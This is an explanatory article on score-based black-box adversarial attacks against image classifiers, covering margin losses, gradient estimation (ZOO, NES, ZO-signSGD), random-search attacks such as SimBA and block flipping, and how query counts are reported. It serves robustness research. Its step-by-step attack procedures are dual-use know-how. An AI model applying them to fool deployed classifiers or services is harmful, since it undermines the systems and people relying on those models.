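# Score-based black-box adversarial attacks and the use of substitute and generative models to reduce queries

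## What does an attacker see who gets only confidence scores?

A score-based black-box adversarial attack alters an input, such as an image, so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The attacker can send inputs to the classifier and read the confidence scores it returns, but cannot see its parameters or internal calculations. Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a model is when its owner offers it only through a remote interface. The classifier under attack is the *target model*, and a *query* is one input sent to it and the answer it returns. Queries cost money, take time and may attract attention, so much of the research aims to reduce their number. Nearly all of it concerns image classifiers.

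### Scores and small changes

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and computes one number per class, called a *logit*. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a model has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and computes the logits 2.0, 1.6 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 1, their sum is 13.34, and the probabilities are 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

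"Score" covers both logits and probabilities. The difference matters little to an attacker who receives all the probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio of any two probabilities equals the gap between their logits (here ln(0.554/0.371), or 0.4).

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as modified test samples that stay similar to the original, for instance under some distance measure, but make the model predict what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet classified the photograph correctly, but classified it as a gibbon with high confidence after a pattern was added that is so faint the figure has to show it amplified.

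"Similar" needs a number, the *perturbation budget* ε. If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker must keep the size of δ at or below ε, and two ways of measuring size dominate:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, every colour value may move by up to a twentieth of the range, all of them at once.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total, so an attacker may concentrate a large change on a few pixels.

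Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. A 299 by 299 pixel image with three colour channels has 268,203 values, and changing each by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.05 but an L2 size of about 26. Neither norm accurately models human vision. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L-infinity budget, which they considered natural, and left better measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

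An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. In both cases the attacker needs a single number that measures how close the current image is to success, and the usual choice is the *margin loss*:

- untargeted: the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class;
- targeted at class t: the highest score of any class other than t, minus the score of t.

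Below zero, the attack has succeeded. In the example, suppose the attacker makes a small change to the cat photograph and then a second one, both within the budget:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Untargeted margin | Margin for target "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 | cat | 0.183 | 0.479 |
| After the first change | 0.508 | 0.416 | 0.076 | cat | 0.092 | 0.432 |
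| After the second change | 0.437 | 0.483 | 0.080 | dog | −0.046 | 0.403 |

The first change halves the untargeted margin without changing the label. An attacker who sees the scores therefore knows that the change helped and can build on it, while one who sees only the label can't tell that it helped. The last column shows why targeted attacks need more queries. The two changes that switched the label from "cat" to "dog" barely brought the image closer to "fox".

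Definitions of the margin vary slightly between papers. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) cuts the margin off at zero, since the attack stops there. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, regardless of class. This equals the untargeted margin while the model is right, but it never falls below zero, so the attacker also has to check the predicted label.

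### What the gradient would add

An attacker with full access to the model, a *white-box* attacker, does not have to try changes out. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues write as a repeated update:

x(next) = Π( x + α · sign( ∇L(x, y) ) )

L is the loss for the true class y, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability and so grows as that probability falls. The gradient ∇L has one entry for every number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Software with access to the model's parameters can compute all the entries in one backward pass through the network. The update uses only the sign of each entry and moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then keeps the image within the budget. Under L-infinity, it clips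 any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. An attacker who uses the margin loss subtracts the step instead of adding it, because the aim is to lower that loss.

Mądry and colleagues tested how good PGD's results were by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became the usual standard of comparison. Their evidence is experimental, and they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

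An attacker who sees only scores can evaluate the loss L at any image, since L depends only on the returned probabilities, but cannot backpropagate through the model to get ∇L. For a 299-by-299 color image, a query gives one loss value, while a backward pass would give 268,203 partial derivatives. The attacker has to infer a useful direction by comparing the scores of slightly different images, and each comparison uses up queries.

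*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) compares attacks with and without access to gradients. On Inception v3, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, twenty PGD steps with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 succeeded on 99.9% of images. Under the same budget, NES, which estimates the gradient from scores, succeeded on 80.3% within 10,000 queries, using 1,660 on average when it succeeded. The gap in success disappeared on a network for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 that was trained to resist adversarial examples. There, twenty PGD steps succeeded on 47.2% of images, and Moon and colleagues' own score-based search succeeded on 48.0% with up to 20,000 queries per image. On that network, an attacker without gradients needed more queries but succeeded about as often, at least compared with such a short PGD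 run.

### Three kinds of black-box access

NIST calls an attack *black-box* if the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system and may be able to submit queries. Researchers distinguish three black-box settings by what the target model returns.

In the *transfer* setting, the attacker gets no feedback from the target model before the final attempt. The attacker makes an adversarial example on a local model, where gradients are available, and submits it in the hope that the target errs too. Adversarial examples tend to carry over between models trained for the same task, even when the architectures are quite different, which is called transfer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, ties the success of transfer to how closely the local model's decision boundaries resemble the target's and how well the local attack finds examples that generalise.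 Its example is a malware author who must get past a victim's detector without being able to test against it. Local models usually need data, however, and many published attacks assume data from the same distribution as the target's training set. Under NIST's terms, that assumption makes an attack *grey-box*, between black-box and white-box.

In the *score-based* setting each query returns confidences. Full score vectors are the usual assumption in research, but commercial services often return only the few highest. An attacker who sees just the top class and its probability would still notice the cat's score drop from 0.554 to 0.508, but could not compute the margin, because the runner-up is hidden. A targeted attack suffers more, since the class it aims for may not appear in the answer at all. (The token probabilities that some language-model services return are scores of the same kind,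 a softmax over the logits of a vocabulary.)

The *decision-based* setting returns only the predicted label. Because the label changes only at the boundary between two classes, decision-based attacks tend to start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. Score-based attacks instead start from the original image and try to cross the boundary within the budget.

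In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how their targeted attacks on Inception v3 performed as the attacker received less feedback, with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05. With all the scores, they reached the target class on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, success was 90% and the median was 2.7 million, on a smaller sample of 100 images. At the price they quoted for one commercial image service, $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the top label.

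Those figures describe the methods of 2018, and decision-based attacks have improved a great deal since. For their survey, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a strong score-based method, to the case where only the top score is returned. It clearly beat the older attack built for that case, but SignFlip, a decision-based attack, mostly did better still, even though it ignores the score. The score helps only if someone has worked out how to use it, and Suya and colleagues had found just one earlier attack designed for partial scores, although they consider partial scores the most likely situation with deployed services.

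### Counting successes and queries

Most experiments set a *query budget*, the largest number of queries allowed per image, as well as a perturbation budget. This cap is realistic when queries are rate-limited or cost money. Some attackers have no such limit, for example when the model runs on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both budgets. Experimenters normally attack only images that the model already classifies correctly. Papers also report the mean and median number of queries, commonly computed over successful attacks only, because a failed attack has no query at which it succeeded.

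That convention can make a weak attack look efficient. For example, a test set might have six easy images and four hard ones. Attack A breaks the six easy images in 100 queries each and fails on the rest, so its mean is 100. Attack B also breaks the easy images in 100 queries each, but it breaks the four hard ones too, in 5,000 each. Its mean is 2,060, although it is as fast as A on every image A breaks. The median is 100 for both, so it doesn't reflect the hard images. Real test sets contain such images, and Zheng and colleagues found that those far from the model's decision boundary took more queries across a range of methods.

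The effect is large in practice. On the resistant CIFAR-10 network, Moon and colleagues recorded a success rate of 29.5% and a mean of 2,872 queries for NES. Bandits, a later gradient-estimating attack, had a success rate of 38.6% and a mean of 1,877 queries, about a third fewer. On the images that NES had also fooled, Bandits averaged only 520 queries, less than a fifth of the NES figure. Harder images raised its overall mean. If Bandits broke everything that NES broke, the additional images averaged roughly 6,300 queries each.

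Moon and colleagues therefore treat the mean over a common set of images as the fairer measure. *Prior Convictions* (2018), which introduced Bandits, addresses the problem in two other ways. It compares the mean number of queries at equal success rates, and Bandits used fewer than NES at every rate. It also plots the share of images broken against the number of queries spent. These curves show the failures, since they stay below 100% when some images remain unbroken after all 10,000 queries. A mean is close to meaningless without a success rate and a query budget, and means from attacks with different success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks.

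### Substitutes and estimated gradients

Early research on black-box attacks used two methods to work without access to the target model's gradient. Papernot and colleagues (2016, 2017) trained a *substitute model*, a local network that imitates the target's outputs, and used its gradients to create adversarial examples, relying on these to transfer, meaning to fool the target as well. Chen and colleagues (2017) instead developed ZOO, an attack that estimates the target's own gradient by making small changes to individual pixels.

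Substitute models and direct gradient estimation both needed many queries or were unreliable at first. Examples made on substitutes did not always transfer to the target model, and they transferred least often in targeted attacks. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier took on the order of millions of queries with either method. Direct estimation then came to need far fewer queries, and by 2019 Moon and colleagues wrote that its success rate had overtaken that of substitutes. Later attacks combine the two methods, and Suya and colleagues call them hybrid attacks. Some use a local model to choose a better starting point or better directions for the queries, and others use the target model's outputs to improve the local model.

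## How can a gradient be estimated from scores?

Two queries are enough to approximate one entry of the gradient, the partial derivative of the loss with respect to one number in the image. Let f(x) be a loss that the attacker computes from the returned scores and wants to lower, such as the margin. Let e be an array the size of the image, with a 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. For a small width h, Taylor's theorem gives

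f(x + he) = f(x) + h f′ + (h²/2) f″ + (h³/6) f‴ + …

f(x − he) = f(x) − h f′ + (h²/2) f″ − (h³/6) f‴ + …

where the primes mark derivatives with respect to that one number. Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(x) and f″, and dividing by 2h gives the *central difference*:

f′ ≈ ( f(x + he) − f(x − he) ) / 2h

The central difference has an error that shrinks with the square of h. The error of the *forward difference*, ( f(x + he) − f(x) ) / h, includes a term in f″, so it shrinks only in proportion to h. For the function x³ at x = 1, where the true derivative is 3, a width of 0.1 gives 3.31 by the forward difference and 3.01 by the central one, while a width of 0.01 gives 3.0301 and 3.0001. However, the forward difference uses the same f(x) for every position, so estimating all the partial derivatives of an image with d numbers takes d + 1 queries instead of 2d.

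*A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces gradient estimates of this kind back to the 1950s. Methods that use them are called *zeroth-order*, meaning that they use only a function's values, not its derivatives. Older derivative-free solvers are poorly suited to images. For example, the version of COBYLA in a standard Python library accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than the number of values in a single ImageNet image.

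### ZOO: a few pixel values at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applies the central difference to individual pixel values, with h = 0.0001. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 values, and each requires two queries, so estimating a full gradient takes 536,406 queries. A gradient-based attack may need hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient.

ZOO uses *coordinate descent*, which estimates only part of the gradient at a time. In each iteration, the attack picks 128 positions, estimates their partial derivatives with 256 queries, and changes only the values at those positions. The size of each change comes from ADAM, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of past derivatives and of their squares. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the derivative by the curvature. They estimated the curvature from f(x) and the two queries already made at each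 position, so this took almost no extra queries. However, ADAM usually ran faster and ended with smaller perturbations.

For large images they added three measures:

- The attack optimises a small perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. This leaves far fewer derivatives to estimate, but a successful perturbation may not exist among such coarse patterns.
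- If progress stalls, the attack moves to a finer grid of 64 by 64 and later 128 by 128 pixels, starting from the perturbation it has found so far.
- On the finer grids it picks positions more often in regions where the perturbation has already grown large. These tend to lie near the main object and not in the corners.

ZOO minimises the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a margin, instead of fixing a perturbation budget. It computes the margin from the logarithms of the probabilities because a well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class, which leaves a margin computed from raw probabilities almost flat. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the target class started at a probability of 0.0006%. A tenfold rise, to 0.006%, would change the margin by about 0.00005 with raw probabilities and by 2.3 with logarithms.

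### Changing every pixel at once

An attacker can also change all the numbers together, along a random direction u. The difference quotient then approximates the *directional derivative* ∇f·u, which is the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of u. Multiplying this single number by u turns it back into an array the size of the image:

g = (∇f·u) u

If the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate g is correct on average. Entry i of g contains the product of uᵢ with every entry of u. The products with other entries average to zero and the square of uᵢ averages to 1, which leaves the i-th entry of the gradient. An attacker who draws u from the unit sphere has to multiply the result by d, because the squared entries then average 1/d.

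For example, the loss f = 2a − b has the gradient (2, −1). Its derivative along the direction (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1, and multiplying this by the direction gives (1, 1). Its derivative along (1, −1) is 2 + 1 = 3, which gives (3, −3). The average of (1, 1) and (3, −3) is (2, −1), the true gradient. An attacker who used only the first direction would get the wrong sign for b and move it the wrong way.

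The average was exact because the two directions are perpendicular and there are as many of them as inputs. With an image, the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the directions, and an estimate from a single direction is very unreliable. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, faced this problem when estimating the gradient of the distance to the decision boundary in a decision-based attack. They averaged over 20 random directions per step and found that this worked better than going coordinate by coordinate. *AutoZOOM* (2018), a successor to ZOO, also replaced pixel-wise estimates with estimates along random directions.

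### NES and mirrored pairs

Ilyas and colleagues arrived at nearly the same estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising without derivatives. NES replaces the loss at x by its average over a cloud of random images around x. Let π(θ | x) be the density of this cloud, a normal distribution centred on x with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The gradient of the average is

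∇ ∫ f(θ) π(θ | x) dθ = ∫ f(θ) ∇π(θ | x) dθ = ∫ f(θ) π(θ | x) ∇log π(θ | x) dθ

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The derivative now applies to the density, which the attacker knows, so the attacker needs only the values of f. If each random image is θ = x + σδ, where δ is standard normal noise, then ∇log π = δ/σ. The gradient is therefore the average of f(x + σδ) δ/σ, which the attacker can approximate by sampling δ.

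In this form each sample takes one query, but the estimate is close to useless. Suppose f is the probability of "cat", 0.554, and σ is 0.001. Every sample then contributes about 554 times a random noise pattern. Those patterns cancel only over an enormous number of samples, and the small differences that carry the information drown in them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore sampled in mirrored pairs, δ and −δ:

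g = average over pairs of ( f(x + σδ) − f(x − σδ) ) / 2σ · δ

The 0.554 cancels within each pair, and what is left is the central difference along a random direction. They used a population of 50 noise patterns per step, or 25 pairs. (Their printed pseudocode would make 100 queries, but the median of 11,550 queries that they report divides into exactly 231 steps of 50.)

### The signed step

With forward differences, all directions share the query at x, so 50 queries cover 49 directions instead of the 25 that paired differences allow. *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this estimator in ZO-signSGD, which keeps only the sign of each entry of the estimated gradient. The NES attack also keeps only the signs, so *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) treats it as ZO-signSGD with a projection added. Both methods are still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition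 Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to a diffusion model, and in its notation they differ only in that NES uses paired differences and ZO-signSGD uses forward differences.

One round of either attack under an L-infinity budget runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws q random directions.
2. The attacker queries the target model at the shifted images, which takes 2q queries with mirrored pairs or q + 1 with forward differences, and computes the loss from each answer.
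3. Each difference in loss, divided by the width and multiplied by its direction, gives one rough gradient. The average over all q directions is the estimate.
4. Every number in the image moves by a fixed step α against the sign of its entry in the estimate.
5. Any number outside the perturbation budget or the valid range of colours returns to the nearest permitted value.
6. If the image is now misclassified as intended, or the query budget is used up, the attack ends. Otherwise the next round starts from the new image.

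Apart from the first three steps, this is the PGD attack of a white-box attacker.

The method takes signs because noise can make a few entries of the estimate extremely large. A step in proportion to the estimate would spend most of its length on those entries, while a signed step moves every pixel value equally far. Liu and colleagues also proved that, because the sign discards the size of the gradient, the method may converge only to a neighbourhood of a solution, though using more directions per step makes that neighbourhood smaller. They state in the abstract that, in their worst-case analysis, ZO-signSGD needs √d times as many iterations as the same method with true gradients. For Inception v3, √d is about 518.

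*ZO-AdaMM* reports this weakness in experiments where ZO-signSGD and NES each ended with either a high attack loss or a large perturbation. Its proposed method, which adds momentum and adaptive step sizes, converged faster and to smaller perturbations. The weakness matters less for an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget, who can stop as soon as the label changes and does not need to reach a minimum.

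### How wide should the differences be?

Increasing the width (h, σ or μ, depending on the paper) raises one error and lowers another. With a large width, the estimate describes the loss averaged over a region instead of the loss at x. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, bound this bias for the forward difference. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, the estimated directional derivative along a unit vector is off by at most Lμ/2, so the bias vanishes as the width goes to zero.

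A small width, however, makes the difference between two scores so small that rounding and other noise can hide it. Suppose a partial derivative is 0.5 and the width is 0.0001, so the two losses differ by 0.0001. If the service rounds its scores to three decimals, the two rounded values will usually be identical and the estimate will be zero. Occasionally they will round in different directions and differ by 0.001, which makes the estimate 5, ten times too large. With a width of 0.01, the same rounding can shift the estimate by at most 0.05. A change of 0.0001 would also disappear when the attacker saved the image in a common 8-bit format, which stores colours in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004.

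Random directions give a stronger signal than single pixels. A NES pair with σ = 0.001 shifts every value in the image by about 0.001, and the directional derivative it measures is typically as large as the gradient's length. ZOO shifts one value by 0.0001 and measures one entry of the gradient, which on Inception v3 is typically 518 times smaller than the gradient's length. When ZOO works at full resolution, the NES pair therefore produces a difference in loss about 5,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that numerical accuracy was a concern but argued that a successful attack usually doesn't need an accurate gradient.

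Narrowing the width does not reduce the error that comes from sampling so few directions. According to the *Primer* of Liu and colleagues, the expected squared error of the estimate grows in proportion to d, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of directions, and remains even if the width goes to zero. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a variance-reduced estimator that broke a small network for handwritten digits 5.92 times faster than the plain one. The gain was smaller with an update rule that already damped the noise. The speedup is measured in iterations, so it equals the saving in queries only if both estimators use the same number of queries per iteration.

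### Why an estimate that is almost all noise still works

The sampling error has a simple geometry. Let u₁ to u_q be random directions that are *orthonormal*, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1, and let the estimate be the sum of (∇f·uₖ) uₖ over all of them. This sum is the projection of the gradient onto the space that the directions span. Cheng and colleagues show that no vector built from the same measurements can be relied on to point closer to the gradient. The share of the squared gradient that it captures is

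( (∇f·u₁)² + … + (∇f·u_q)² ) / ‖∇f‖²

The q directions can be extended to a complete set of d perpendicular directions, whose shares add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem. Because the directions are chosen at random, with none favored, each contributes 1/d on average, so the expected share for q directions is q/d.

The share is also the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and with q = 50 the share is 0.00033. The typical cosine is the square root of that, about 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of 89 degrees, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. NES draws its directions independently and does not make them perpendicular, but independent random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

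An estimator can be correct on average even if each estimate points almost at right angles to the true gradient. Multiplying the projection by d/q makes the average correct, but it also makes a typical estimate about 55 times as long as the true gradient. Nearly all of this length is noise perpendicular to the gradient, which cancels only when many estimates are averaged.

A step along such an estimate still tends to lower the loss, because the measurement tells the attacker which way along the direction is downhill. Let v be the estimate scaled to length 1. For a loss whose gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, a step of length η satisfies

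f(x − ηv) ≤ f(x) − η ∇f·v + (L/2) η²

The right-hand side is lowest at η = ∇f·v / L, where it guarantees a decrease of (∇f·v)² / 2L. This is the squared cosine times the decrease guaranteed by a step along the true gradient. On average, a step estimated from q random directions therefore makes q/d of the progress of a true gradient step. The attack needs d/q times as many steps, and each uses about q queries, so q cancels and the total number of queries grows with d. Cheng and colleagues derive such a bound for convex losses and note that it does not depend on q, so taking many steps with rough estimates requires about as many queries as taking fewer steps with more accurate ones. They leave open the non-convex case, which includes neural networks, so the bound is only a guide here.

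The median targeted NES attack on Inception v3 needed 11,550 queries in all, whereas the bound, taken literally, would require hundreds of thousands for the equivalent of each gradient step. This is partly because the noise differs from step to step and partly cancels as the steps add up, while the small component along the gradient recurs. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the 5,775 mirrored pairs of the median attack would be equivalent to one estimate with 5,775 directions. Its cosine with the true gradient would be about 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for a single step with 25 pairs. The gradient does change, but slowly. In *Prior Convictions*, the true gradients at successive steps of NES attacks had a cosine of about 0.9.

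A rough estimate can work partly because undefended networks are easy to fool. An experiment in *Prior Convictions* gave the attacker the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. One step of size 0.05 with these signs fooled the network on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.018 to the true gradient gets only about 50.6% of the signs right, if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed. Over 150,528 values, that still gives about 1,700 more right signs than wrong ones, and the attack repeats the step hundreds of times.

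*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is hard to improve on when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Each difference quotient gives one linear equation about the gradient, and least squares is the standard way to solve a system with far fewer equations than unknowns. With few queries and many dimensions, the NES estimate agrees with the gradient almost as well as the least-squares solution does. Later attacks therefore save queries by using prior information about the gradient, such as the previous step's gradient in the Bandits attack or the gradient of a substitute model.

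### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and then on Inception v3. They reported iterations and running time, and the query counts for ZOO in the table are calculated from those iterations at 256 queries each.

| Attack | Target model | Goal | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | MNIST network | targeted | 98.9% | up to 768,000 for each value of c |
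| ZOO | CIFAR-10 network | targeted | 96.8% | up to 256,000 for each value of c |
| ZOO | Inception v3 | untargeted | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| ZOO | Inception v3 | targeted, one hard image | succeeded | about 3.9 million |
| NES | Inception v3 | untargeted | 77.8% | mean 1,735, limit 10,000 |
| NES | Inception v3 | targeted | 99.2% | median 11,550, limit 1 million |

On the small datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO tried up to nine values of the constant c for each image. It nearly matched a white-box attack that minimised almost the same loss with true gradients. The white-box attack succeeded every time, and ZOO's targeted perturbations were about the same size as the white-box attack's on MNIST and 5% larger on CIFAR-10. Examples made on a substitute model reached the target class in at most 27% of cases on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10.

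Inception v3 was harder to attack. The 88.9% success rate was measured on 150 images, with a limit of 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes, per image. The perturbations were on average about three times as large as those of the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the attack estimated only 192,000 partial derivatives in that time, fewer than the number of values in the image. But the attack worked on the 32 by 32 grid, which has only 3,072 values, so it estimated each derivative there more than 60 times on average.

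The targeted test used a single image, chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Inception v3 classified the image as a bagel with 97% confidence, and the attack had to change the label to grand piano. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227. Without importance sampling, it needed 17,403 iterations, or about 560,000 more queries. Without the gradual change to finer grids, it did not succeed within 20,000 iterations.

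Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The untargeted figures come from *Prior Convictions*, which also tested NES with an L2 budget, where it failed on 34.4% of images and averaged 2,938 queries when it succeeded. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) reports ZO-signSGD failure rates of 10.6%, 7.8% and 2.2% on three ImageNet networks under an L-infinity budget, with averages of 927, 887 and 687 queries.

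Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but they did not run the attacks side by side, because ZOO minimises an L2 distance over a fixed number of iterations. ZOO's successful untargeted perturbations on Inception v3 had an average L2 size of 1.2. A single NES step, which moves all 268,203 values by 0.01, has an L2 size of about 5.2, and the budget of 0.05 per value allows up to 26. Some of the saving in queries therefore comes from allowing larger perturbations, which makes the task easier, and the table doesn't show how much comes from that and how much from using random directions.

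## How can an attack search without estimating a gradient?

A search attack proposes a change to the image, sends the changed image to the target model, and keeps the change if the margin loss has fallen. Otherwise it returns to the previous image and proposes another change. It makes a decision after almost every query, whereas a NES attack uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient each time it moves the image. If the cat photograph has a margin of 0.183, the search attack discards a change that raises the margin to 0.21 and keeps one that lowers it to 0.092. The next change is then kept only if it lowers the margin below 0.092.

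*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) traces this procedure, known as random search, to work by Rastrigin in 1963. Each proposal builds on the best image so far, instead of being an unrelated image drawn from within the budget. In the version described in *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), a proposal is also accepted if it leaves the loss unchanged, whereas Square Attack accepts it only if the loss falls.

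The rule uses only which of two losses is larger, so search attacks don't need tiny changes that approximate a derivative. A NES pair shifts each value in the image by about 0.001, while a search attack with a budget of 0.05 may move a value by 0.1 at once, from one edge of the permitted range to the other. Such a large change usually alters the scores enough that they still differ after rounding.

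### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, an attack whose search takes fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA starts with a list of orthonormal directions and a step size α. In each round it picks a random direction q and queries the model with αq added to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting αq, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. Each direction therefore takes one or two queries, and Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5.

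Trying both signs works because the probability changes almost linearly over a short distance, so if adding q raises it, subtracting q should lower it.

SimBA never uses the same direction twice, and its directions are perpendicular, so no step cancels an earlier one. By Pythagoras' theorem, T accepted steps of size α produce a perturbation with an L2 size of α√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a size of 4. Halving the step size would allow four times as many steps for the same perturbation size.

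"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" tests two sets of directions. In the pixel version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In SimBA-DCT, each direction is a wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine detail. SimBA-DCT starts with the one-eighth of the patterns with the lowest frequencies and adds more if these run out. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency patterns but for only 73% of the single pixel values.

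| Attack on ResNet-50 | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels | untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | untargeted | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| SimBA, pixels | targeted | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | targeted | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

The low-frequency version is faster on a typical image but fails more often. In targeted attacks, it had still failed on a few percent of the images after 60,000 queries, apparently because no suitable perturbation exists among such smooth patterns. It was also no faster on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where SimBA-DCT averaged 353 queries and the pixel version 322.

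Guo and colleagues' comparison with NES is less convincing. They report that NES needed an average of 28,174 queries for an untargeted attack and 20,614 for a targeted one, although targeted attacks are harder. They ran NES with its default settings, which may have been a poor fit for the untargeted test. NES averaged 1,660 queries in Moon and colleagues' untargeted test on Inception v3, which had a limit of 10,000 queries.

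SimBA needs only one score, so it also works when a service returns an incomplete list of labels and scores. Guo and colleagues tested it on Google Cloud Vision, which returns its top labels with confidences. SimBA removed the original top three labels from the results for about 70% of 50 images, within 5,000 queries per image.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports an experiment in which SimBA searched along directions built from the main patterns in the gradients of substitute models. These directions worked clearly better than single pixels, but about as well as well-tuned cosine patterns, and sometimes slightly worse. A fixed list of directions used for every image probably can't do much better. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA also adds only small changes and cannot undo a poor one later, because all its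 directions are perpendicular.

### Why the best perturbations sit in corners

Under an L-infinity budget, each value in the image may move by at most ε, so the permitted images form a box around the original. Near the original, the loss is approximately linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient. The attacker can minimise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is +ε. Intermediate values are never better, so the minimum is at a corner of the box. A signed gradient step aims for the same corner.

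A neural network is not linear across the whole box, so the argument does not prove that the best perturbation is at a corner, but measurements suggest that it is usually close to one. Moon and colleagues ran white-box PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and found that most of the changes were at the limits. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 examples from AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, and found that 70% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε.

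An attacker who considers only corners chooses a plus or minus sign for each value and needs no step size. But the number of sign combinations for an Inception v3 image has more than 80,000 digits, so the attacks make the choice manageable by giving many neighbouring values the same sign.

### Flipping blocks, from coarse to fine

The parsimonious attack of Moon and colleagues begins with a coarse grid. For Inception v3, they used a perturbation of 256 by 256 pixels, enlarged to the size of the image, and divided it into blocks of 32 by 32. With three colour channels, this gives 192 blocks, all of which start at −ε. The attack tries to raise the cross-entropy loss by moving some of them to +ε:

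1. It takes a batch of 64 blocks and flips each in turn, with one query per block, to measure how much the loss would rise.
2. It ranks the blocks by this gain and measures the top one again, since earlier flips may have changed its value. If the block still leads and its gain is positive, the attack flips it for good. If not, the block goes back into the ranking with its new gain.
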